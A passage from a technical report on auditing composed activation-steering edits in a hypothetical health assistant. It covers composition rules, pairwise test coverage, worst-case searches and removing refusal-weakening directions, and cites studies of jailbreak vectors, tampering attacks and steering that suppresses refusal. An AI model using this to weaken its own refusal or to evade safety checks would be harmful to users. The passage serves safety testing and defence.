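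The gate compares the query with the key and never examines the edit, so it offers no protection against a bad entry. *Similarity Is Not Validity* describes a cache entry that answers a question about the tallest mountain in the Alps with the Matterhorn, when the tallest is Mont Blanc. Anyone who asks that question matches the entry perfectly, so the cache returns the wrong answer. A person reading the cache could spot this error, but could not spot an error in an activation edit by reading it. Liu and colleagues leave malicious edits to future work.

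An auditor should get answers to these questions, and test them where she can:

- Who can add, change or delete an entry, and does a second person have to approve it?
- Does the manifest also record who wrote each entry?
- Can one user's entries affect another user's answers? She can store a harmless preference from one test account and look for its effect in a second.
- How much traffic does a new entry attract? An edit for a rare drug that suddenly matches 5% of all queries has a badly placed key, whether by accident or not.
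- Can the operator really delete an entry? If many memories share one matrix, as Jumle's design allows, there is no separate row to erase, and the operator may have to rebuild the matrix from the entries that remain.

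## Testing edits in combination

Even if every edit in the health assistant's library has passed its own tests and the retriever always picks the right ones, the model still receives four edits at once. The composition rule mostly determines how well the individual test results predict the combined effect of the four edits.

### Sums, averages and rescaled averages

Suppose refusal is one quantity that edits push up or down, and the model stays safe as long as the total push away from refusal is below 1.0. Two edits that each push away from refusal by 0.6 both pass when tested alone. When the system combines them, the model still passes if the system averages the edits, because the push stays at 0.6, but fails if it adds them, because the push rises to 1.2.

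Several published designs add edits together, including RISER. Jumle's store also does this when several memories share one matrix. For such systems, the auditor has to determine how many small faults can accumulate in one answer.

A plain average is safer. Let e₁ to e₄ be the pushes that four edits produce alone at full strength α. Their average produces

(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4

which can't be larger than the largest of the four. The same holds for any weighted average whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1, such as DSEM's mixture of retrieved and global vectors. It also holds for every linear effect at once, so the auditor needn't know which effects matter. But the guarantee requires single tests at full α, a dose that no edit reaches in the live average of four. If she has tested each edit only at α/4, its live dose, four of them together can push up to four times as hard as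 the worst result she saw.

Rescaling the average of several edits removes the guarantee that it stays within tolerance. For example, suppose two edits are (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), where the first number measures reassurance and the second measures a push away from refusal. One edit makes answers more soothing, the other makes them blunter, and both weaken refusal slightly. Their average is (0, 0.2). Each edit has a length of about 1.02, and rescaling the average to that length gives (0, 1.02). The push away from refusal is now about five times as large and exceeds the tolerance of 1.0, although each edit alone used only a fifth of it.

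The more nearly two edits cancel, the more the rescaling magnifies what remains. For example, the average of (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) is (0, 0.1), which the rescaling magnifies by a factor of about ten. The set length is the only limit on the magnified component, so in principle the whole edit could go toward weakening refusal. An auditor can compute the factor for any composition by dividing the set length by the length of the average before rescaling, and should test the compositions with the largest factors first.

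### How later layers weaken the case for averages

The argument for averages assumes that effects are linear. The addition at layer 20 is linear, but the layers after it are not. Suppose the model refuses whenever either of two internal signals is above 0.6, and a harmful request sets both to 1. One edit lowers the first signal to 0, and another lowers the second to 0. Each edit alone leaves the other signal at 1, so the model refuses. The average of the two edits lowers both signals to 0.5, so the model complies.

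Real refusal probably depends on several directions and may well work similarly. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), nobody knows how many of these directions an edit can damage.

Averaging edits can also lower one of them to a strength at which it does more harm. Cao and colleagues' insecure-code vector did far more harm at a strength of 2.5 than at 5. In a system with α = 5, averaging that vector with one harmless vector would apply it at 2.5.

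The direction of an edit can be a poor guide to its effect. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that align with texts expressing a concept but suppress the concept when added. An edit that aligns with refusal may therefore suppress it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a vector made for one task with four others of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had a normalised effect of 0.824, and the others had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, three vectors made for other purposes had larger effects (0.612 to 0.665) than the intended vector (0.544), while a random vector had an effect of 0.175.

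The vectors in that comparison were much larger than the model's natural changes in activation, and smaller edits probably behave more linearly. The auditor can check this for her own system by running a few hundred averages and counting how often the harmful compliance rate clearly exceeds that of the worst edit in the set. If this almost never happens, she has some reason to trust the tests of individual edits, but if it happens often, the linear guarantee doesn't hold for this model.

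### Experiments on combined steering

Researchers have mostly tested whether edits keep their intended effects when combined. In 2024, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots tried to merge several steering vectors into one, with little success. Adding the vectors at different layers worked better.

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, used the second approach on four Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They made one vector to change the language of the answer, one to make the model comply with harmful requests (a "jailbreak" vector) and one to shorten answers. They scaled each vector to length 1, then added it at a layer and strength that had worked well when it was used alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. They used 70 prompts for each condition, and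 the score was the harmonic mean of the grades for relevance and for each intended effect.

Combining the language and jailbreak vectors scored higher on average than written instructions in all four models, as did combining both with the conciseness vector. The language and conciseness vectors together generally scored lower than instructions, and their scores varied more across languages. The comparison favors the jailbreak combinations because models often refuse written instructions to comply. Still, the vector that weakened refusal kept working alongside another edit. Adding a harmless edit to a dangerous one gives no protection if both keep their full strength.

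Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. Their jailbreak and language vectors were nearly perpendicular, while their language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. In Qwen2.5 32B, adding the jailbreak vector lowered the score only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers. They call this evidence preliminary. Even if the rule holds, an auditor shouldn't assume perpendicular edits are safe, because here the lack of overlap would have left the harmful effect intact.

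Results were worse in a larger test of style vectors. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made 36 of them, for traits such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. They tuned each vector alone, looking for the strongest effect that kept coherence at 75 or more out of 100, and then combined vectors in pairs:

| Rule | Model | Trait score | Change from single vectors | Coherence |
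|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with overlap removed | Qwen2.5 7B | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | Qwen2.5 7B | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of length-1 vectors, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 7B | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
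| | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

(When two vectors had different best layers, the first and third rules fell back on the second, so these rows partly overlap.)

In Subbiah and colleagues' tests, applying the vectors at different layers produced some of the least coherent text. One likely reason is that they considered only layers 16 and 20, and moved one vector by a single layer when both worked best at the same one. Kang and colleagues' language vector acted at a much earlier layer than their other vectors. An operator can't assume that either result will hold for another library.

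Averaging length-1 vectors, the rule closest to the health assistant's, kept the text coherent. As Subbiah and colleagues added a third and fourth trait, the text became even more coherent, but the traits faded. This is at least partly because the average of n perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 1/√n, so at a fixed α the edit shrinks with every vector added. With four vectors, most of the rules produced either no trace of the intended traits or their opposites.

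When edits are combined, one can weaken another, which is dangerous if the weakened edit was meant to be protective. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. At one layer, its vectors differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8, so the longest dominated when they were added together. Cosine similarities between vectors for different tones ranged from −0.45 (concise and expert) to 0.46 (casual and empathetic), so some pairs partly cancelled and others reinforced each other.

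To detect crowding out, Ghasemi and colleagues use a gain that is positive only if every intended trait improves. For summed tone vectors on Llama 3.2 3B, this gain fell from +2.52 with one tone to +0.44 with two and −0.13 with three. Yet the average score with three tones was still higher than without steering (5.49 versus 5.22 out of 10). An average over traits can therefore hide the loss of one of them. In the health assistant, "Reassure a worried relative" could suppress "Warn about drug interactions" while the overall grade rose. The auditor should grade the intended effect of each edit separately in every combination.

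ORBIT rotates the activation instead of adding the summed trait vectors to it. It takes the part of the activation that lies in the space spanned by the trait vectors, turns it toward the wanted traits without changing its length, and leaves the rest unchanged. An optional small addition strengthens weak traits. Ghasemi and colleagues tested ORBIT on pairs drawn from deception, evil, sycophancy, humour and empathy. Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.66 out of 10 for the intended traits without steering, 1.69 with summed vectors and 3.44 with ORBIT. Three of the five traits are undesirable, so a library of vectors that appears to have almost no effect under one composition rule can have harmful effects under another. An operator who changes the rule therefore needs to test the combinations again, even if the stored vectors stay the same.

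The starkest figures come from Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, who used constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish in 10 to 50 words. Their method doesn't edit activations inside the model. It appends a trained vector for each behaviour to the end of the prompt, joined by another trained vector that stands for "and". These are the shares of answers from Qwen3-8B that met every constraint:

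| Method | Pairs used in training | Pairs with a new behaviour | Triples with a new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |

The steering vectors' poor performance in combination is weaker evidence against combining edits than it seems. Radevski and colleagues give no score for the same vectors applied one at a time, and the text they produced was mostly broken, so the vectors may not work individually either. The effect of token order matters more for auditors of systems that combine edits. Reordering three steering tokens changed accuracy by more than 20 points on average. Order doesn't affect vectors summed at one layer, but an auditor of steering tokens has six orders to test for each triple.

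None of these studies looked for harm that neither edit causes alone. An auditor has to search for such harm herself, and she needs a plan that covers many combinations with few tests.

### Covering every pair with few tests

Software testers face the same problem with settings. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs on three operating systems, with three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. That makes 36 combinations, of which 34 are allowed. If a fault needs only two particular settings, such as one browser with one database, a tester can find it without trying all 34. She needs a covering array, which is a list of tests in which every allowed pair of settings appears at least once. Nine tests are enough here, and no shorter list can work, because the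 operating systems and browsers alone form nine pairs.

RISER suits this method well. If the auditor again rounds its six strengths to five levels, numbered 0 to 4, then 25 tests cover every pair of levels. For every x and y from 0 to 4, the auditor sets the six levels to

x, y, x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y, x + 4y

and subtracts 5 as often as needed to bring each back into the range 0 to 4. The levels of any two vectors determine x and y, so each pair of levels occurs exactly once. Covering every triple takes at least 125 tests.

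The number of tests a library of edits needs depends heavily on how many edits can be active at once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that six tests cover every on/off combination of each pair among ten switches, which have 1,024 possible settings. By its formula, 14 tests would be enough for 1,000 switches. But those tests turn on about 500 switches each, on average, and the health assistant always applies exactly four edits, so that count doesn't apply to it.

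The auditor therefore needs sets of a fixed size that together contain every pair of edits, which is known as a covering design. Suppose a library has seven edits and the retriever returns three for each query. There are 35 possible sets and 21 pairs. Each set contains three pairs, so the auditor needs at least seven sets. If the edits are numbered 1 to 7, the sets 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356 contain every pair.

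The same count works for the full library. A thousand edits form 499,500 pairs, and a set of four contains six of them, so a plan needs at least 499,500 / 6 = 83,250 sets. They form 166,167,000 triples, and a set of four contains four of those, so covering every triple needs at least 41,541,750 sets. Each set then has to answer a full batch of queries. With 200 queries for each of the five measures used on single edits, the cost at one strength is:

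| What the plan covers | Sets of four | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 250 | 250,000 |
| Every pair | 83,250 | 83 million |
| Every triple | 41,541,750 | 42 billion |

A large operator could afford the plan for pairs. The plan for triples is hardly practical, and is only about a thousand times cheaper than testing every possible set. Cutting the batch to ten harmful requests per set would bring the pairs down to 832,500 answers. However, ten clean answers only rule out failure rates above about 26%, so the smaller batch would find little except pairs that fail often.

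### Testing only the pairs that occur

Most of the 499,500 pairs never reach a patient. The auditor finds those that do by running only the retriever over a log of real queries. Suppose a million queries produce 20,000 different pairs, 4% of the total. Covering them would take at least 3,334 sets.

The real number will be higher, since the pairs that occur don't divide neatly into sets of four. A simple method is for the auditor to pick the logged set that contains the most pairs not yet covered, then repeat until none are left. If this takes 6,000 sets, the full batch of queries requires six million answers instead of 83 million. The retriever has returned every set in this plan, so the auditor wastes no tests on unreachable sets.

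This method may not find the shortest plan. Serra and colleagues note that for switches, finding the shortest plan becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. An auditor can still use a plan that is somewhat longer than necessary.

The auditor can also use the Good–Turing argument to estimate how often new queries will contain pairs missing from the log. If 5,000 of the 20,000 pairs appeared in only one of the million queries, the next query will contain 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.005 new pairs on average, so at most one query in 200 will include a pair outside the plan. The main reason to test pairs is that whole sets of four edits are much harder to cover, but testing pairs is useful only if failures usually come from pairs.

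### Whether failures need only a few factors

In ordinary software, testing small combinations of settings usually reveals most faults. According to Qin and colleagues, Kuhn and others analysed fault reports from several projects and found that testing all pairs could detect over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. A similar study found that covering every group of six settings would reveal nearly all faults. Qin and colleagues also examined 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that a suite's coverage of value combinations was a valid predictor of how many faults it detects.

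Programs behave this way because a typical fault is triggered by a condition such as "if the browser is Firefox and the network is a VPN", and programmers rarely write conditions with many parts. A model that sums edits has no such conditions. Four edits that each push away from refusal by 0.3 add up to 1.2, over the tolerance of 1.0, yet any three of them reach only 0.9. A plan that covers every triple could still miss this failure, because it needn't include that set of four. Averages avoid this problem, as far as the linear argument holds.

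Evidence from machine learning is mixed, and none of it comes from edit libraries. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They degraded the picture in 20 ways (five kinds of damage, such as blur, at four strengths) and the question's text in another 20, such as typing errors. They ran all 400 combinations, collecting 2.6 million answers in total, so they could see exactly what any smaller test plan would have missed. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was blurred and when only the question was garbled, but answered "Brown" when both were.

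Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, failed in at least one combination on 29% and 26%, respectively, of the questions that each had answered correctly under all 40 single changes. Of the questions that also passed the 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% failed in another combination. Most of the failures were real, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, while fewer than 1% of matched passing answers turned into failures.

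Covering arrays found fewer vulnerable questions than two other ways of choosing tests. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of picture damage and the type and strength of text damage as four factors. With 25 tests per question, arrays covering every pair of factors found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest combinations first found 65% and 68%, and using an order learned from failures in the other three models found 80% for both. An auditor with records from an earlier version of the assistant, or from a similar system, should use them to decide what to test first.

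A question counts as vulnerable in this study if it fails in any of 400 combinations, which is a harsh standard. Only about 0.5% and 0.4% of the individual combinations run on those questions failed, so a user who meets one combination at random would rarely notice a problem. These low averages also help explain why other researchers report that small tests predict combined effects well.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva, Hartung et al., 2026) applied up to three kinds of change at once to the inputs of four image models and one language model. With six levels for each change, counting "none", there are 216 combinations. The researchers ran the 91 that involve at most two changes, trained a small prediction model on the results, and used it to predict accuracy for the 125 that involve three. Errors on aggregate accuracy were generally below 7%, though they reached 11 points in the region where all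 three changes were severe. The method also worked with four changes. The researchers warn that it can fail when three or more changes interact in ways that pairs don't reveal, and they recommend testing some triples where a tester suspects this.

Arif and colleagues predict how often a model is right on average, while Wan and Wang look for the specific questions it gets wrong. Tests of pairs may therefore predict the health assistant's overall failure rate fairly well but still miss many of the queries that fail. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, lists how coverage of a model's internal states relates to the goals of testing as one of the field's open problems.

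The auditor can borrow a rule from Arif and colleagues to check whether two edits interact. If two changes act independently, their success rates multiply. Suppose the model refuses 98% of harmful requests with one edit and 97% with another, each at its live strength. With both, it should refuse about 95%. If the measured rate is 80%, the edits interact, and the auditor should test that pair in more sets of edits and with more attacks.

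### Weights, strengths and prompts

Completing the plan for pairs shows only that each pair has passed in at least one set of four, with particular weights, at one strength and on one batch of prompts. Changing any of these can bring out a failure:

- **The other two edits.** A pair that passed alongside "Use plain words" may fail alongside an edit that also weakens refusal.
- **Weights.** The health assistant gives each edit a quarter, but a system that weights edits by similarity might give one of them 70%. A test with equal weights says little about that mixture.
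- **Strength.** As with single edits, the highest strength isn't always the worst. For Qwen2.5-VL, more than half of the vulnerable questions that Wan and Wang missed at maximum strength failed when they lowered the text damage by one level.
- **Prompts.** Another batch might contain an attack or a particular question on which the same set fails.

The auditor can treat strength and type of attack as further factors. Testing all 6,000 sets at three strengths would take 18 million answers. She could instead split each set's 200 harmful requests among the three strengths, which adds no answers, but finding no failures would then limit the failure rate at each strength to about 4.5% instead of about 1.5%. Since most sets will pass easily, a sensible compromise is to split the requests at first and run the full batch only on sets that fail or come close to failing.

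## Searching for the worst composition and limiting what can be composed

To find harmful compositions that random samples and plans for pairs miss, the auditor has to look for the worst one on purpose. If H is the probability of a harmful answer, she wants

max H(x, S, w, α)

where x is the prompt, S the set of edits, w their weights and α the strength. The health assistant always gives each of its four edits a weight of a quarter, at one strength, so only the prompt and the set vary.

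Across all possible prompts, this maximum is probably close to 1 for most models, with or without edits. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) reports that, under one simple prompt trick, six of seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters complied with between 77% and 99.7% of 572 harmful requests. The auditor therefore fixes a pool of requests, with rewordings and known attacks, and measures how much worse the edits make the model on that pool.

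### Injected compositions and live queries

In an injection search, the auditor bypasses the retriever and applies any composition she likes. This can overstate the danger, because she may find a dangerous composition that no query would trigger. In a query search, she rewords queries, sends them through the real retriever and keeps the changes that make the answers worse. Any failure she finds this way can happen to a user, but the search understates the danger because it misses dangerous compositions that only untried queries would trigger.

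If c(x) is the composition that the retriever produces for the prompt x, the live maximum is the highest value of H(x, c(x)). Every live pair of prompt and composition is also open to the injection search, as long as both searches use the same pool, so

worst found by queries ≤ live maximum ≤ injected maximum

The injection search may stop short of its own maximum, however, so its worst result isn't a ceiling on the live system.

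Suppose the unedited model answers 2% of the pool harmfully. The figures below are invented, and give the share of requests that drew a harmful answer from the worst set or wording found:

| Injection search | Query search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 55% | Users can reach the dangerous sets |
| 62% | 4% | The dangerous sets are out of reach, or the query search missed them |
| 5% | 40% | The injection search was too weak, or the test script applies edits differently from the live software |
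| 5% | 4% | Neither search found much, though a better one might |

In the second case, the auditor still has to find out which explanation is right by trying to trigger the worst sets one at a time.

### Searching by injection

The simplest method is to test every one of the most frequent sets. In the earlier sample of 5,000 queries, 4,100 sets occurred once and 200 occurred twice, so the more frequent sets account for the other 500 queries. If there are 60 such sets, running 200 harmful requests through each produces 12,000 answers. The auditor then knows which of the 60 is worst on those requests, but the 60 sets cover only about a tenth of traffic.

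She can go beyond the log by growing bad sets greedily. She takes the ten single edits with the highest harmful compliance rates, tries each with all 999 possible partners, keeps the ten worst pairs, and repeats the step for threes and fours. With the 1,000 single tests, this takes at most

1,000 + 10 × (999 + 998 + 997) = 30,940

trials instead of 41 billion. At 20 requests per trial, that is about 619,000 answers. As with single edits, the auditor should retest the worst results on fresh requests. If every set had a true rate of 5%, about one of the 30,940 would still show seven or more harmful answers out of 20 by luck.

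Greedy growth also misses edits that are harmless alone but harmful together. It helps a little to measure the probability the model assigns to the words that open a refusal, because that probability can drop even when the model still refuses every time. The auditor should also start some runs from random pairs of edits.

A gradient search treats the weights as continuous. It starts from an equal mixture of all 1,000 edits, computes how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of refusal, shifts weight toward the edits that lower it most, and repeats. The final mixture may contain 40 edits at unequal weights, which the live system never produces. The auditor therefore rounds the mixture by keeping the four edits with the largest weights and setting each weight to one quarter. She then tests that set and checks whether a query can trigger it. RISER's router outputs continuous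 strengths, so she can skip the rounding there, but she still has to check whether a query can trigger the mixture.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, use curvature, a measure of how abruptly the model's behaviour changes as the steering vector shifts, to estimate the 15 directions in which the model is most sensitive. This takes 12 prompts and about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU. The 15 directions held only 1% to 5% of each vector's squared length, but steering along them alone pushed behaviour the wrong way for 53% to 100% of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. One vector meant to strengthen refusal in Qwen2.5 7B cut it from 78% to as little as 36%. When the sensitive directions were removed from the vector, refusal rose to between 88% and 98%.

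This works well for catching edits that do the opposite of their label, but not for finding the worst harm, because strong steering along the sensitive directions mostly produced incoherent text in the refusal tests. When Azizi and colleagues reversed the vectors to weaken refusal, the cleaned vector worked best. Qwen failed to refuse 80% of harmful requests with it, compared with 68% with the original vector. Cleaning an edit this way therefore makes it more effective for harmful purposes as well as helpful ones.

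### From a bad set to a query

Part of the reachability check is exact. The health assistant retrieves a set only if the query's vector q is more similar to each of its four keys than to any of the other 996. That gives 4 × 996 = 3,984 conditions of the form

q · (kᵢ − kⱼ) > 0

where kᵢ is a key in the set and kⱼ is one outside it. These are linear inequalities, and standard software can decide whether any vector satisfies them all. If none does, the auditor has proved that no query in any language can trigger the set.

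The test excludes sets only when the library is large compared with the length of the keys. With 1,000 linearly independent keys, every set passes. A set may also pass even if no text produces the required vector. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of extremely simple queries on which even the best embedding models fail to retrieve the right documents. The auditor can have a language model write questions that touch on all four subjects and run only the retriever on them. If 100,000 attempts never produce the set, ordinary users probably won't produce it either, though a determined attacker might.

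The query search must use trial and error because the retriever's jumps leave no gradient to follow. As in the rewording test, queries with small margins are good starting points. The auditor should also vary the conversation around each request. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) keeps the harmful request and the attack fixed while changing the context, and concludes that a success rate measured in the model's default state can be an incomplete guide to robustness. In the health assistant, changing the context may affect both the model and which edits are chosen.

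### Why neither search proves a maximum

Proving that a search has found the worst case would require covering every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A query search can therefore give only a lower limit on the worst case. An injection search also runs on a sample of requests, and both greedy and gradient methods can settle on a set of edits that no small change makes more harmful, even when a quite different set would do more harm.

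Formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically, can't yet fill the gap. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), its main methods still work only on small networks, though recent progress suggests that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) offers proofs for guardrail classifiers, which label text as safe or harmful. These proofs cover only the classifier's final step, and only regions of activations around the harmful examples supplied. When a proof fails, it yields activations that nobody can turn back into a prompt, which leaves the reachability problem unsolved.

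An auditor can prove some properties of the retriever and the arithmetic, for instance that no query triggers a certain set or that no edit exceeds a certain length, but she can't prove what the model will write.

### Edits generated on the spot

HyperSteer generates each vector from an instruction and a query, so the auditor has no sets to search. She can search over queries for each instruction if the operator fixes the instructions, but she has to vary both if users can influence them. She can use gradients through the whole system to guide the search because there is no retriever to cause jumps, but she still has to turn the result into real text.

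For an injection search, the auditor can generate several thousand vectors from varied texts, record their lengths and directions, and search the region they occupy. Sun and colleagues found that vectors generated for the same instruction pointed in similar directions, so she can test a few per instruction and give more attention to outliers. The region will include vectors that the network never generates, and no list of inequalities can determine whether any text would produce a given vector.

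The pool should include languages and instructions unlike those in the generator's training. Yang and colleagues tested a second generator, FLAS, on Gemma 2 2B. On a scale from 0 to 2, its intended effect was 1.06 points in English but only 0.47 on average in four other languages.

### Whether internal tests predict failures from prompts

An injection search is useful for judging a live system only if tests on a model's internals are evidence of what users can do with text. Che and colleagues studied this for ordinary models. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B lose its knowledge of dangerous biology, producing 65 versions. They then attacked each version with five prompt-based attacks and six that alter activations or weights, and used a multiple-choice test to measure how much knowledge returned.

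Two of the six methods briefly retrained the model on relevant material. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions, and matched or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Retraining therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve.

An activation edit resembles another of the six methods, which perturbs the activations rather than the weights. That method's success correlated with the success of the five prompt attacks but did not bound it. Correlations with the institute's attacks were weaker, and the clear ones came from pruning the weights and from fine-tuning on harmless text. Adding internal tests to prompt tests modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors. A second experiment used nine models, mostly trained to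 refuse harmful requests, which were too few to show a reliable correlation. All the models derive from Llama 3 8B.

A cautious estimate can also be very loose. The version whose knowledge had been removed most successfully scored 26% on the biology test, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this to 28% and the best internal attack to 66%. Mishra and colleagues found a wider gap in a version of Llama 3 8B hardened by training on perturbed activations. That model complied with none of the harmful requests under the prompt trick and with 91% of them under steering.

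They also give a reason for such gaps. There are only countably many prompts, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can, which Mishra and colleagues prove for mean-difference vectors. Even if a vector forced a match at one token, the activations would diverge at the next. In tests on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, an algorithm recovered the original prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

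The proof rules out exact matches between prompted and steered activations, but prompts can still produce similar behaviour. Prompts containing 32 or 64 examples of compliance also broke Llama 3.2 1B's refusals, even though they moved its activations further from the steered ones. The theorem is also less reassuring for a system like the health assistant, whose own software adds the edit. Every query to such a system produces an edited state, and the retriever determines which one.

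An auditor should try several settings for any internal test she uses. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models and searched for effective settings for each pair of model and attack. The models' built-in defences largely failed under this search.

### Caps, approved sets and margins

The operator can make the worst case easier to find by allowing fewer compositions. Capping the length of the final edit takes one line of code and stops sums and rescaled averages from magnifying a fault without limit. The operator still has to search below the cap, because a cap of 3, for example, would have allowed Cao and colleagues' insecure-code vector at its most harmful strength.

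A low cap also weakens the intended effect. Yang and colleagues tested A-PSR, a strong recent method, on Gemma 2 9B. It gained 1.30 points out of 2 on its intended effect and worsened eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Some weak edits improved other scores, so a system that needs only a slight change of tone may lose little under a strict cap.

Limiting the assistant to two edits per answer would cut the number of possible sets from 41 billion to 499,500. Testing each set on 200 harmful requests would take about 100 million answers, which a large operator could manage. For the warfarin question, the assistant would still apply the two medical edits but would drop "Use plain words" and "Answer first, explain afterwards". How much the limit worsens answers depends on the task, as it did when RISER could use only one vector.

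A stricter rule lets the system use only sets that have passed a test. The auditor can then try every permitted set, though not every prompt. But testing the 4,360 sets in the earlier log on 200 harmful requests each would require 872,000 answers, and those sets would match only 18% of future queries. For the other 82%, the system would have to use an approved set that shares most of the edits, or the unedited model. Merging near-duplicate edits would raise the share of queries that match. The operator could also apply the rule only to subjects where a mistake is dangerous, such as doses, and leave questions about diet or sleep unrestricted.

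Another option is to apply no edit when the margin is small. *Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a related gate that computes a separate margin for each of several safety principles, using average activations on safe and unsafe examples. In the health assistant, the rule would withhold all four edits from the warfarin question, including the warning about drug interactions, because the fourth and fifth edits are nearly tied. Dropping only the contested fourth edit would keep the other three. Either version creates a new boundary where the margin equals the limit, and a hostile user could look for wordings that switch off a protective edit. The rule also doesn't prevent wrong selections when the margin is large.

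### Removing the part of an edit that weakens refusal

The operator can instead keep every composition and change the stored edits. In their August 2026 study, Li and Kasneci learn a direction r of length 1 for each steering vector v and subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v* = v − (r · v) r

They then stretch the result to the original length. The training looks for an r that makes the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. The r must also keep the intended effect close to the original and avoid adding refusals of harmless requests. Without these two conditions, one cleaned edit made Llama 3.1 8B refuse about 50 percentage points more harmless requests.

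These are the harmful compliance rates at a strength of 1, averaged over three behaviours and seven attack settings, with the worst case in brackets:

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original edit | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Usual refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
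| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The improvement carried over to three automated attacks that the training had not included. The method reduced usefulness only slightly. On average, the cleaned edits had 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect on the three models. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most about four points compared with the original edits. The method also worked on a vector for shorter answers, which has no obvious connection with refusal.

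Averaged over the three behaviours, the cleaned edits never raised harmful compliance more than 4.6 points above the unsteered rate, at any strength or under any attack. But one edit, toward accepting correction, still raised it by 12.5 points on Llama at a strength of 1.5, down from 47.2 before cleaning.

Learning one direction took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU for the two smaller models and 120 minutes on a newer GPU for the largest. At that rate, a library of 1,000 edits would need 1,500 to 2,000 GPU-hours. The method by Azizi and colleagues takes under two minutes per layer, but they didn't test whether it stops edits made for unrelated purposes from weakening refusal.

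A bigger gap for the health assistant is that Li and Kasneci tested only one vector at a time. If an operator removes the same direction from every edit, no sum, average or rescaled average of the edits can contain any of it. Removing a separate direction from each edit doesn't guarantee this, because an edit cleaned of its own direction may still have a part along another's. Yet separate directions work better. On Qwen2.5 7B, a sycophancy vector raised harmful compliance by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the directions learned for three other edits cut that increase to 4.7 points, while removing the vector's own direction brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

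The software could also check each finished composition and withhold it if it points too far against the usual refusal direction. The right limit depends on the model. In tests by Li and colleagues, under one simple attack, harmful compliance rose by about 4 points per unit of strength for each 0.1 of cosine similarity against refusal in Llama 2 7B, and by about 19 points in Qwen2.5 32B. The check would take almost no compute, but it would miss harmful edits that point in other directions. Neither the check nor the removal would catch an edit that makes the assistant give a wrong dose in answer to an innocent question.

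## What adapter routing and mixture-of-LoRA serving show

Researchers have studied per-query selection more with LoRA adapters, which are trained add-ons to a model, than with activation edits. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,300 adapters on public sites for Llama 2 7B alone. Several groups have built systems that choose and mix adapters for each query. An auditor of activation edits can learn from these systems because an adapter also works by changing the model's activations.

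### How an adapter changes activations

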